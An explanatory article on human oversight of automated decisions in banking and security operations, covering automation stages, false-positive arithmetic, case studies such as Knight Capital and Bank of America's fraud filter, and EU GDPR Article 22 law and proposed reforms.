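# Human oversight of automated decisions in banking and cybersecurity: from recommendation to full automation

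## What is automated when a bank or a security team automates a decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means keeping people able to approve, correct or stop a computer system's decisions. Banks use it when software scores card payments for fraud or loan applicants for credit risk. Security teams use it when software flags a login or a machine as suspicious. In both fields, the software handles far more cases than people could review, and a wrong action can turn away an honest customer or cut an employee off from her work. Many organisations therefore let the software assess a case but require a person's approval before it acts.

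An automatic decision takes effect without a person approving it first. Under full automation, a system decides and acts in every case within its scope, and people at most monitor it. Organisations often move towards full automation in stages. They first run a new system in shadow mode, where it processes live cases but its outputs affect nothing. Next comes recommendation mode, where the system proposes an action and a person decides. Only later do they let it act alone on some cases. Dividing a decision into steps makes it easier to see what changes from one stage to the next.

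### Two cases, four steps

Suppose a customer pays £400 to an online electronics shop at two in the morning. The shop's request reaches the bank that issued the card, and the bank's software gathers what it can about the amount, the shop, the device and the card's recent history. A model turns this into a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the payment more closely resembles past fraud. The software compares the score with a threshold the bank has set, picks a response, such as approving the payment, declining it or asking the customer to confirm it in the banking app, and sends that response to the shop. All of this has to happen very quickly because the customer is waiting.

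Now suppose an employee's laptop starts copying files to an unfamiliar server. Monitoring software records the programs running on the laptop and the connections it makes. A detection model compares this activity with the laptop's usual behaviour and raises an alert. A person or a program then chooses whether to ignore the alert, ring the employee, or isolate the laptop, which means cutting its connections to everything except the security team's tools. Finally, if the choice is to isolate the laptop, a command cuts those connections.

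Decisions in a bank and in a security team pass through the same four steps, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) calls information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The paper proposes that a designer can set the degree of automation separately for each step, from fully manual to fully automatic. A security team might automate only the implementation of an action, so that an analyst decides to isolate a laptop and software does it after one click. Software could also select the action and leave a technician to disconnect the laptop by hand.

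Hardly anyone argues about automating the first step, collecting data. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a large bank whose systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day, more than any staff could collect by hand. Disputes about oversight mostly concern the third and fourth steps, where a score leads to an action that affects a customer or a colleague.

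Automating the early steps still changes the work that remains. An analyst who used to search through logs now reads alerts, and she may come to accept them even when other evidence shows they are wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design first by its effects on human performance, and second by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its actions. But Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with an earlier critic that models of this family may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is therefore safer to use the four steps to describe who does what than to predict how well people will do it.

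### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the system treats as harmful, as when the £400 payment was honest and the bank declined it. A false negative is a harmful case that the system treats as harmless, such as an intrusion that never raises an alert. If the bank raises its threshold, it declines fewer honest customers but lets more fraud through. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. Only a better model or better data can reduce both kinds of error at once.

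How many of the alarms are false depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful. Take some invented numbers. Out of a million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.1%. The model flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and only 1% of the honest ones, which sounds good. It therefore flags 900 frauds and misses 100. But 1% of 999,000 honest payments is 9,990, so the bank ends up with 10,890 flagged payments, of which about 8% are fraud. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

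share of flagged cases that are truly harmful = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the base rate were 1% instead of 0.1%, the same model would be right in about 48% of the cases it flags.

If the bank in this example requires a person to confirm every decline, it still automates nearly all of its payment decisions. Its staff review 10,890 payments, and the other 989,110 go through automatically, including the 100 missed frauds. Reviewers who see only flagged payments can approve the legitimate ones, but they can't catch false negatives.

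### The two meanings of "supervised"

The word "supervised" causes confusion in this field because it has two unrelated meanings. In supervised learning, developers train a model on past cases labeled with the right answer. For card fraud, they might take two years of payments, mark each one as fraudulent or legitimate based on what customers later reported, and adjust the model until its scores separate the two groups as well as they can. This training ends before the model scores its first live payment. In supervised operation, a person watches or approves what the system does while it is in use.

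Whether a model learned from labelled data does not determine whether a person reviews its decisions. The model that declined the £400 payment may have learned from millions of labelled payments, yet nobody reviewed its decision before it took effect. This combines supervised learning with an automatic decision, and if the bank handles every payment this way, it is full automation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes defensive systems that learn a statistical picture of normal activity and flag departures from it. A system can learn such a picture from unlabelled records, and the laptop detector may have done so. If it did, and an analyst must approve every isolation, it combines unsupervised learning with human supervision.

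*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge, found that financial firms now report wider use of generative and agentic AI than of supervised learning. "Supervised" here refers to a machine-learning technique, not to human oversight, so the finding does not show who approves decisions or whether firms are giving up human control. The relevant comparison for oversight is between supervised operation and full automation.

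### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The Financial Stability Board defines the common forms of supervised operation. A person *in the loop* approves each action before it takes effect, like the analyst who has to click before a laptop goes offline. The Board considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim.

A person *on the loop* lets the system act and intervenes periodically or when needed. A fraud team that watches a stream of automatic declines and releases the mistaken ones is on the loop. Each decline is still an automatic decision, because the customer is refused before anyone on the team sees it. The Board's definition also covers a person taking over when a system has low confidence in its output. In practice, a system that must refer uncertain cases to a person decides only the remaining cases alone, whereas one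 that people only watch and correct is fully automated.

A person *in command* need not handle individual cases. She decides how much the system may do by itself and sets its limits. She might let it isolate laptops, but never a server that runs payments. The Board intends this role for highly autonomous systems. It separately lists the kill switch, which lets people halt or constrain a system by shutting it down or by returning its work to humans in stages. One organisation can use all of these together. For example, a manager sets the threshold, a team monitors the declines, and payments above some large sum wait for approval.

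Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, uses the terms differently, counting any point at which a person can veto the result as a human in the loop, even if the review comes later. His main example is XBOW, an AI system that searches software for security holes. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, but also acknowledged that their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches works on a rival system, so he is not neutral, but this admission came from XBOW's makers. The four steps help explain the dispute, since the scanning ran by itself while people controlled the submission.

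### Rules, models and agents

The software may be of very different kinds. A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote, such as "hold any payment above £1,000 to a shop this card has never paid before". It gives the same result every time, and staff can read why it fired. A statistical model derives its conditions from data and returns a score. It can detect combinations that nobody would think to write down, but it can represent normal activity only as completely as its data do. Ghanem adds that an adversary who understands how a model was developed can evade it or corrupt what it learns.

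An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps through tools, with limited human direction. Given the laptop alert, an agent might pull the login records, find an odd account, look for that account on other machines, and propose isolating three laptops, although the alert named only one. Mayoral-Vilches distinguishes automation, which executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, which adapts to situations its designers never programmed. He worries that buyers who mistake automation for autonomy will cut back oversight just when they need it.

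The four steps also describe agents less well, because an agent repeats them many times within one case, choosing each time what to gather next. Requiring a person to approve each action is then ambiguous, since it could mean approving every database query or only the isolation. One practice the Financial Stability Board describes is to define in advance which of an agent's actions are off limits and which require a person's approval.

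More capable software does not necessarily get less human supervision. Fixed rules are the simplest of the three, and a bank can let them run without anyone approving individual results. But the bank with the 80 million daily signals built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them, and its fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before use. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the same months of 2026, the bank's fraud losses fell by more than a fifth. The Financial Stability Board gives the agent part of the credit, although a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the agent's share. The analysts can hardly review each of the millions of payments the bank processes every day, so an approved rule presumably runs on most of them without human review.

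Some settings allow agents to work without approval. The rules prohibited human interaction in the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Ghanem reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. This is strong evidence of ability, but weaker evidence for running such a system on a company's live network, where a bad patch can interrupt business.

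In June 2026 Reuters (2026) reported that 52% of financial-sector respondents to the Cambridge survey had "active agentic adoption", and described agentic AI as systems that plan, reason and execute tasks with limited human oversight. The figure does not show that half the industry runs such systems, because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance counted the 29% of firms that were piloting agents as well as the 23% that had reached its more mature stages, "scaling" or "transforming". The survey's measure of adoption also tracks how far a firm has taken the technology, so a firm whose agents only draft recommendations for staff could presumably count as "scaling". The share was 57% among fintechs (younger, technology-based financial firms) and 45% among traditional institutions. Fintechs made up 203 of the 352 firms in the sample, so the overall figure is weighted towards them. Firms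 responded between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Fintech News Switzerland.

A later British survey deals more directly with what agents may do alone. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published it on 26 October 2026. Its figures on agents cover only the 105 firms that completed the full survey, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Of these firms, 80% had deployed agents. Most of the agents recommend actions while people decide and execute, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). About 2% of respondents, perhaps two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

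## The costs of a wrong automatic action and of a late one

In the example of the million payments, the detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest payments, yet only about 8% of its flags are correct. It flags about eleven honest customers for every fraud it catches. Whether a bank can accept that depends on what it does with a flagged payment.

If every flag blocks a payment, the bank stops 900 frauds and refuses 9,990 customers who did nothing wrong. Some of them will use another card, but others will be at a till with no other way to pay. Nobody at the bank looks at these refusals, so the bank finds out about a mistake only if the customer complains.

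If a flag only opens a review and the payment goes ahead in the meantime, honest customers notice nothing, but the 900 frauds also go through and the bank has to try to recover the money. The bank could instead hold each flagged payment until a reviewer has looked at it. That would turn the 9,990 refusals into delays, and the harm would depend on the length of the queue. At five minutes a case, 10,890 reviews take about 908 hours, or a day's work for 121 people. A bank that receives a million payments a day and employs 40 reviewers would clear 3,600 flags and carry 7,290 over to the next day, when another 10,890 arrive.

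A bank in that position can hire more people or look for a better detector. A cheaper option is to raise the threshold until the queue is manageable, or to drop the review and act on the flags directly. Regulators fined Bank of America in 2022 for dropping the review, and again in 2026 for a monitoring system that left suspicious activity unexamined.

### Why a wrong action costs more than wrong advice

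A wrong recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it. A reviewer who follows every recommendation offers little protection, but she still limits how fast errors take effect because she can approve only so many cases an hour. Software that acts without approval can make thousands of mistakes before anyone understands the first one.

These mistakes also tend to repeat. A tired analyst makes occasional errors, but a faulty program makes the same error every time the same conditions come up, on every machine that runs it. An average such as "1% of honest payments" doesn't show whether the same customers are affected repeatedly. The 9,990 wrongly flagged payments may include a nurse's shopping week after week, because she works nights and buys things at three in the morning.

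Some actions are also hard to undo. A bank can release a payment it has held, and a security team can reconnect a laptop, but a completed share trade is hard to reverse because someone else now owns the shares. Even when the bank could easily reverse an action, the person it harmed may not know what happened or may be unable to reach anyone who can correct it.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

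Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. Its code still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that stopped the small orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the installation.

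When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, with no working counter to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of small ones, resulting in 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

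Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or stop the faulty trading. Between about 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also pooled positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

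The findings are mostly evidence against relying on a person in the loop, because the people watching were far too slow. The SEC faulted Knight for depending on a tool that "relied entirely on human monitoring" and could not stop orders by itself. The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls that keep erroneous orders from reaching the market. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already had such a control, which shut them down automatically when they passed their loss limits.

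SMARS was ordinary software that somebody had installed wrongly, so no test of a model's accuracy would have found the fault. In the Commission's view, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

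### When security software attacks the computer it protects

Antivirus programs compare files with descriptions of known malware, which the maker updates constantly, and routinely delete or quarantine any matches without human approval. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the program deleted or quarantined the file, and many of these machines then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to go from machine to machine to fix them.

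McAfee's false positive involved a file found on every Windows computer, but it would hardly have affected the usual error rate, because it was only one file among the millions the product could recognise. To be a useful measure of damage, a false-positive rate has to count the cases in which the system acts and weight each one by what the action breaks.

Microsoft had a milder accident on 13 January 2023. After an update to its Defender product, a rule meant to stop malicious Office macros began deleting shortcuts to ordinary programs from users' Start menus and taskbars. The programs themselves were not deleted, and Microsoft published a script that restored some of the shortcuts. Microsoft also advised customers to switch the rule to audit mode until it was fixed. In that mode, Defender records what it would have blocked without blocking it. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024,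 which crashed Windows machines around the world, was also distributed automatically, though it was not a false positive.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

Unlike Knight, which mostly harmed itself, Bank of America used a filter that harmed people who had just lost their jobs. During the pandemic, the bank issued the prepaid cards that 12 American states used to pay unemployment benefits. If a cardholder reported missing money, federal law required the bank to investigate. Until late September 2020, an investigation could involve comparing where the transaction took place with where the cardholder lived, checking cash-machine camera footage or contacting the cardholder.

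Reports surged over the summer. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A* (2022). If a report met any of them, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and refused the claim. It also froze the account, so the holder could not reach the money in it or receive new benefits on the card.

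The bank faced real fraud. Criminals were drawing benefits and filing false claims for more, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, while identity thieves were robbing legitimate cardholders. Many of the filter's refusals may well have been correct. But the surge in fraud produced both honest victims and dishonest claimants, and three indicators were a crude way to separate them. The Bureau counted about 188,000 reports from customers whom its order defines as wrongly refused, all of which the bank rejected without further investigation. That figure covers only wrongful refusals, so it does not give the filter's error rate.

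The Bureau judged that Bank of America knew, or should have known, that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation from that September, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would require "a detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". This is the overfull queue from the worked example, and the bank dealt with it by using the flag in place of a review.

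Freezes lasted weeks and sometimes months. Some people fell behind on bills or faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars. In California the bank generally told holders of frozen accounts to prove their identity again through the state's employment department, which it had not told about the filter. Customers had a formal right to appeal, but for most of them this meant phoning the department. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it was answering and resolving 1% of its calls. Until March 2021 the bank made an exception only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

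The bank's letters made this worse. Its notices refusing Californians' claims did not mention that it had also frozen their accounts, and some customers never received a letter about the freeze. The bank also ran the filter over more than 11,000 older Californian claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

In March 2021 the bank replaced freezes with blocks, which it would lift once customers verified their identity with the bank. The filter was the same and presumably made the same mistakes, but customers could now have a block lifted without going through the state. Until June, the bank still refused claims solely because of the filter's result.

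The Bureau fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). Both also ordered the bank to compensate customers, whose financial harm came to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A* (2022). The Bureau's order also forbids the bank from freezing an unemployment-benefit card account, or rejecting a report of error on one, solely because of an automated fraud filter. The bank may still use a filter, for example to decide which reports to examine first.

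The OCC has since ended its order, as Hill reported on 18 June in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026). A list of enforcement actions in regreport.info's *OCC bars 2 from banking work; terminates 3 previous orders of enforcement* (2026) confirms that this was the order of 14 July 2022. The OCC has no power to lift the Bureau's separate order, which bans freezing accounts based solely on a filter.

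### The same bank, erring in the other direction

Four months later, the bank was in trouble for doing too little. On 13 October 2026, three American agencies announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against it for violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions law, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026). Software that looks for money laundering normally raises alerts without blocking anything, and investigators decide whether to report the activity to the authorities. This is recommendation mode, which seems cautious because a person decides every case.

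But somebody has to choose how many alerts the investigators see. The bank's own tests repeatedly found reportable activity below its alert thresholds. In 2021 it nevertheless lowered the risk weights overall, in a recalibration whose aim it described as "case load reduction". When it finally lowered its thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need roughly 750 more staff. For most of the period it had no objective limit on how many harmful cases it was prepared to miss.

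The sizes of the two sets of fines are a poor guide to which failure did more harm, because the laws and periods differ. Together, though, the fines are evidence against treating human review as the safe default. Each alert takes up an investigator's time, so requiring a person to examine every one gives the bank a reason to raise fewer. Nobody complains about an alert that was never raised, whereas a customer whose card is frozen calls the bank the same day.

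### Decisions that cannot wait

A bank has to approve or decline a card payment in a shop within seconds. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer instant euro transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. An antivirus program has to decide whether to block a file before it runs. These intervals are too short for a person to review the decision usefully, so the choice is between automatic approval and automatic refusal. If a bank allowed only a person to decline a card payment, it would have to approve all one million payments in the worked example, including the 1,000 fraudulent ones.

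Full automation is well established and common. Banks use it for ordinary card payments, mail systems use it for spam, and brokers use it for the order limits that Knight Capital lacked. Security teams run playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that start when a certain kind of alert arrives. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) lists blocking network addresses, isolating machines and revoking a user's access among the actions that current tools can carry out with minimal human input. Banks are more hesitant to automate core financial decisions that face the customer, which the Financial Stability Board attributes to the higher risks and the difficulty of explaining a model's output.

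In security, waiting can also make the problem bigger. An intruder who controls one laptop will usually try to reach other machines from it. If the number of compromised machines doubled every ten minutes, to use an invented rate, an analyst who approved the isolation after ten minutes would have two machines to deal with. If she was busy with another alert and approved it after an hour, she would have 64. Wrongly isolating one laptop, by contrast, loses an employee perhaps an hour of work, and the security team can reverse it with a click. Under these conditions, isolating laptops automatically could be worthwhile even if the system were wrong most of the time. The same reasoning would not apply to a server that processes payments, where one wrong isolation might stop thousands of customers from paying.

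How fast real intruders move is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the remedy. CrowdStrike, which sells automated response among other security products, reported that in the intrusions it investigated, criminals took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine to another in 2024, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. If these figures are roughly right, an attentive analyst could stop the average attack before it spread, but not the fastest. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026), the OCC, a regulator with no product to sell, found in its May 2026 risk report that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks on financial institutions. That finding is a supervisor's judgement about the trend and does not measure how long defenders have to respond.

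Waiting for approval is only one source of delay. Mohsin and colleagues cite an IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach. When a breach has gone unnoticed for that long, a ten-minute wait for someone to approve isolation hardly matters. Automatic containment saves time only after the software has raised an alert, and only if that alert would otherwise have waited in a queue.

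*CyberAId* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys in which about two thirds of security teams could not keep up with their alerts, and most breaches followed alerts that nobody had investigated. Mohsin and colleagues cite a study that found 4,484 alerts a day per team, of which analysts ignored 67%. The same paper reports that as many as 99% of alerts may be false, and elsewhere gives 80%. Both figures come from other publications and are rough at best. If the 99% figure were correct and a team isolated a machine for every alert, it would wrongly cut off about 4,440 machines a day to contain 45 real intrusions. The overload is a good reason to automate the sorting of alerts. Automatic response, which people often use the overload to justify, needs either a much smaller set of alerts that are nearly always right or an action so mild that mistakes hardly matter.

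The platform that Fatouros and colleagues propose for financial firms would act alone where the step is reversible and the threat already known, such as blocking an address that attackers have used before. It would refer ambiguous cases to a person when its confidence was too low, and severe actions that are hard to reverse would always need explicit approval. This division is sensible, but the team has yet to validate the platform in the four financial settings it has planned. Mohsin and colleagues report less work for analysts and better coordination with their AI assistant, but they tested it in a simulated network, where isolating the wrong machine doesn't disrupt a real business. At present, the argument for automatic containment is stronger than the independent evidence for it.

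### Buying time for a review

Some of the time pressure comes from rules that can be changed. British banks must normally deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day, and most transfers arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations have let a bank hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days after it receives the order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and what they need to do, and it is liable for any interest and charges the delay causes them.

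The change is aimed at fraud in which a criminal persuades the customer to send the money herself. Such a payment can look normal to a model because the real customer is using her own phone. Staff may learn more by talking to her than from any score, and a hold gives them time to do so. A hold is also much milder than refusing the payment or freezing the account, although it could still be serious for a family waiting to complete a house purchase.

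The regulations do not help with card payments at a till. A bank also could not safely hold every payment its software flags. In the worked example, only about one flag in twelve is right. It is doubtful that such a flag alone would give reasonable grounds for a hold, so the bank would probably need some further sign of fraud. A longer deadline would not shorten the queue either. The 40 reviewers can examine only about a third of the 10,890 flags raised each day, so the backlog grows by 7,290 a day however long each payment is allowed to wait. The bank would therefore have to limit its holds to the flags its staff can examine.

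## Laws that limit automatic decisions about customers

A bank whose staff can examine only a third of its flagged cases may want software to decide the rest alone. Whether this is legal depends on how the decision affects the customer and which law applies. European Union law restricts some automatic decisions, no matter how accurate the software is. American federal law lets a lender automate a refusal but requires it to give the applicant reasons.

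### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so a bank that makes such a decision outside the permitted exceptions breaks the law even if the customer doesn't invoke the right.

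Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal. A review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

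The article also covers only decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the cancellation of a contract. The GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Declining the £400 payment to the electronics shop is probably too minor, at least if the customer can confirm it in the app and try again. A weeks-long freeze on the account that holds all her money, like those Bank of America imposed on people receiving unemployment benefits, would very likely qualify. Isolating an employee's laptop for an hour probably would not. The article sets no threshold in money or hours, so a bank has to judge the cases in between.

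Article 22 allows a significant automatic decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards. The recitals mention monitoring for fraud and keeping a service secure as possible purposes of such a law.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Consent is a weak basis for a lender because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant who can't get a loan any other way has little choice. Lenders therefore rely mostly on the contract exception, which requires the automated decision to be "necessary" for the contract. On a strict reading, automation is never necessary, because a person could in principle decide any loan application. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly but state that human involvement can be impractical when there are too many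 cases.

A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. This can all happen after the refusal, so nobody has to be involved when the software turns her down, and a person reviews the case only if she asks. How much this right helps her therefore depends on whether she knows about it and can reach someone. Bank of America's customers also had a right to appeal, but most of them could hardly get through on the phone.

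### When a credit score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

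The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score can itself be a "decision" under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA's software calculated the score without human involvement. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

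The Court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. Article 22 would not cover SCHUFA's calculation, and the bank would have to give the customer an explanation it could not provide, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duties on SCHUFA, which has the information.

The judgment did not ban credit scores, because an agency can still rely on one of the three exceptions. The Court left the German court to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid exception, but expressed serious doubts that it did.

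### Advice that staff nearly always follow

After SCHUFA, Article 22 may apply to a bank in recommendation mode even though a person makes every decision. If employees nearly always follow the software's advice to refuse, a court may treat the advice as the decision.

It is unclear how widely the judgment applies. The gap that troubled the Court arose because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A bank that runs its own model can explain both the score and the refusal, so there is less reason to look past the lender's decision to the score. But the 2018 guidelines support much the same conclusion for a different reason: a clerk who approves everything has no real influence on the result. Neither the guidelines nor the Court gave a percentage above which advice becomes a decision.

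A bank measuring how often its staff follow its model's recommendations should look at refusals separately. Suppose the model assesses 1,000 loan applications and recommends approving 800 and refusing 200. Staff accept all the approvals and overturn four of the refusals, so they have followed 99.6% of all recommendations and 98% of the recommended refusals. At a second bank with the same model, staff overturn 40 refusals. They have still followed 96% of all recommendations, but only 80% of the refusals. An applicant with a poor score therefore has a much better chance of a different result at the second bank. The finding in SCHUFA was about what happened to people with poor scores, so the first bank should be more concerned about the 98% than the 99.6%.

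Even that figure doesn't prove that the bank's staff are careless. If the model's refusals are right 98% of the time, a conscientious reviewer would agree with it about that often. Setting a target for overturning refusals would be a bad remedy, because staff would have to approve loans they believed would fail. The bank would do better to show that its reviewers see documents the model did not use, have time to read them, record their own reasons and can approve a loan against the model's advice without getting into trouble. This evidence would show that the reviewers could have changed the result. How many of the model's errors they would catch has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

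### What a company has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment in which Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22, and CK wanted to know what that included.

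The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender could say that she would have passed with one missed payment in the past year instead of three.

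A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy. National law may not automatically rule out access when trade secrets are involved.

The explanation has to match what the company actually did, so a bank that updates its model every month needs to know which version scored each applicant, and on what data. The judgment also gives banks another reason to care about the word "solely", because decisions under Article 22 clearly carry a duty to explain the logic, while it is less clear whether other decisions do. A lender might add a reviewer mainly to avoid having to explain its model, but this gains it nothing legally if the reviewer has no influence on the result.

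### The proposal to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the EU published proposals to reform its data and AI laws, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals To Reform Data And AI Laws* (2025). The European Commission's proposals included a new version of Article 22. It would replace the right not to be subject to certain decisions with a rule that such decisions may be solely automated "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission proposed replacing only the first two paragraphs of the article, so the right to human intervention would remain.

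Critics object to both changes. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticises the Commission for wanting to move away from the general ban. *Beyond Simplification*, from the digital rights network EDRi, describes the change as turning a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi warns that automatic decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and that human intervention risks becoming a formality.

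The first objection is the weaker one, because "forbidden unless A, B or C" and "allowed only if A, B or C" cover exactly the same decisions. The wording might affect how judges read the text in doubtful cases, since courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. That could matter over time, but it would not by itself make any particular loan refusal lawful.

The new contract exception would have a more immediate effect, because a lender could rely on it even if a person could have taken the decision. The Commission justifies the change as a matter of legal certainty, and it has a point. If "necessary" means that only a machine could do the job, the exception covers almost no decisions. But the proposal does little to provide another definition. A recital adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, but this test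 does not compare automated methods with a human decision.

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, has accepted the first objection and largely rejected the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. The Council's presidency confirmed this approach in April in the Council's explanatory note for national delegations, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise would keep the prohibition with limited exceptions, and a recital would clarify that the contract exception can apply even if a human could make the decision.

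The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, again gave people a "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions and kept the right to human intervention. It also kept the easier contract test in the recital. Recitals guide courts but do not create rules, so a judge would have somewhat more freedom than under the Commission's version. A lender defending an automatic refusal would still quote the recital.

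The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries of the position such as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) discuss pseudonymous data, cookies and data breach reporting but do not mention Article 22. This suggests, but does not prove, that the governments made no further large change to the article.

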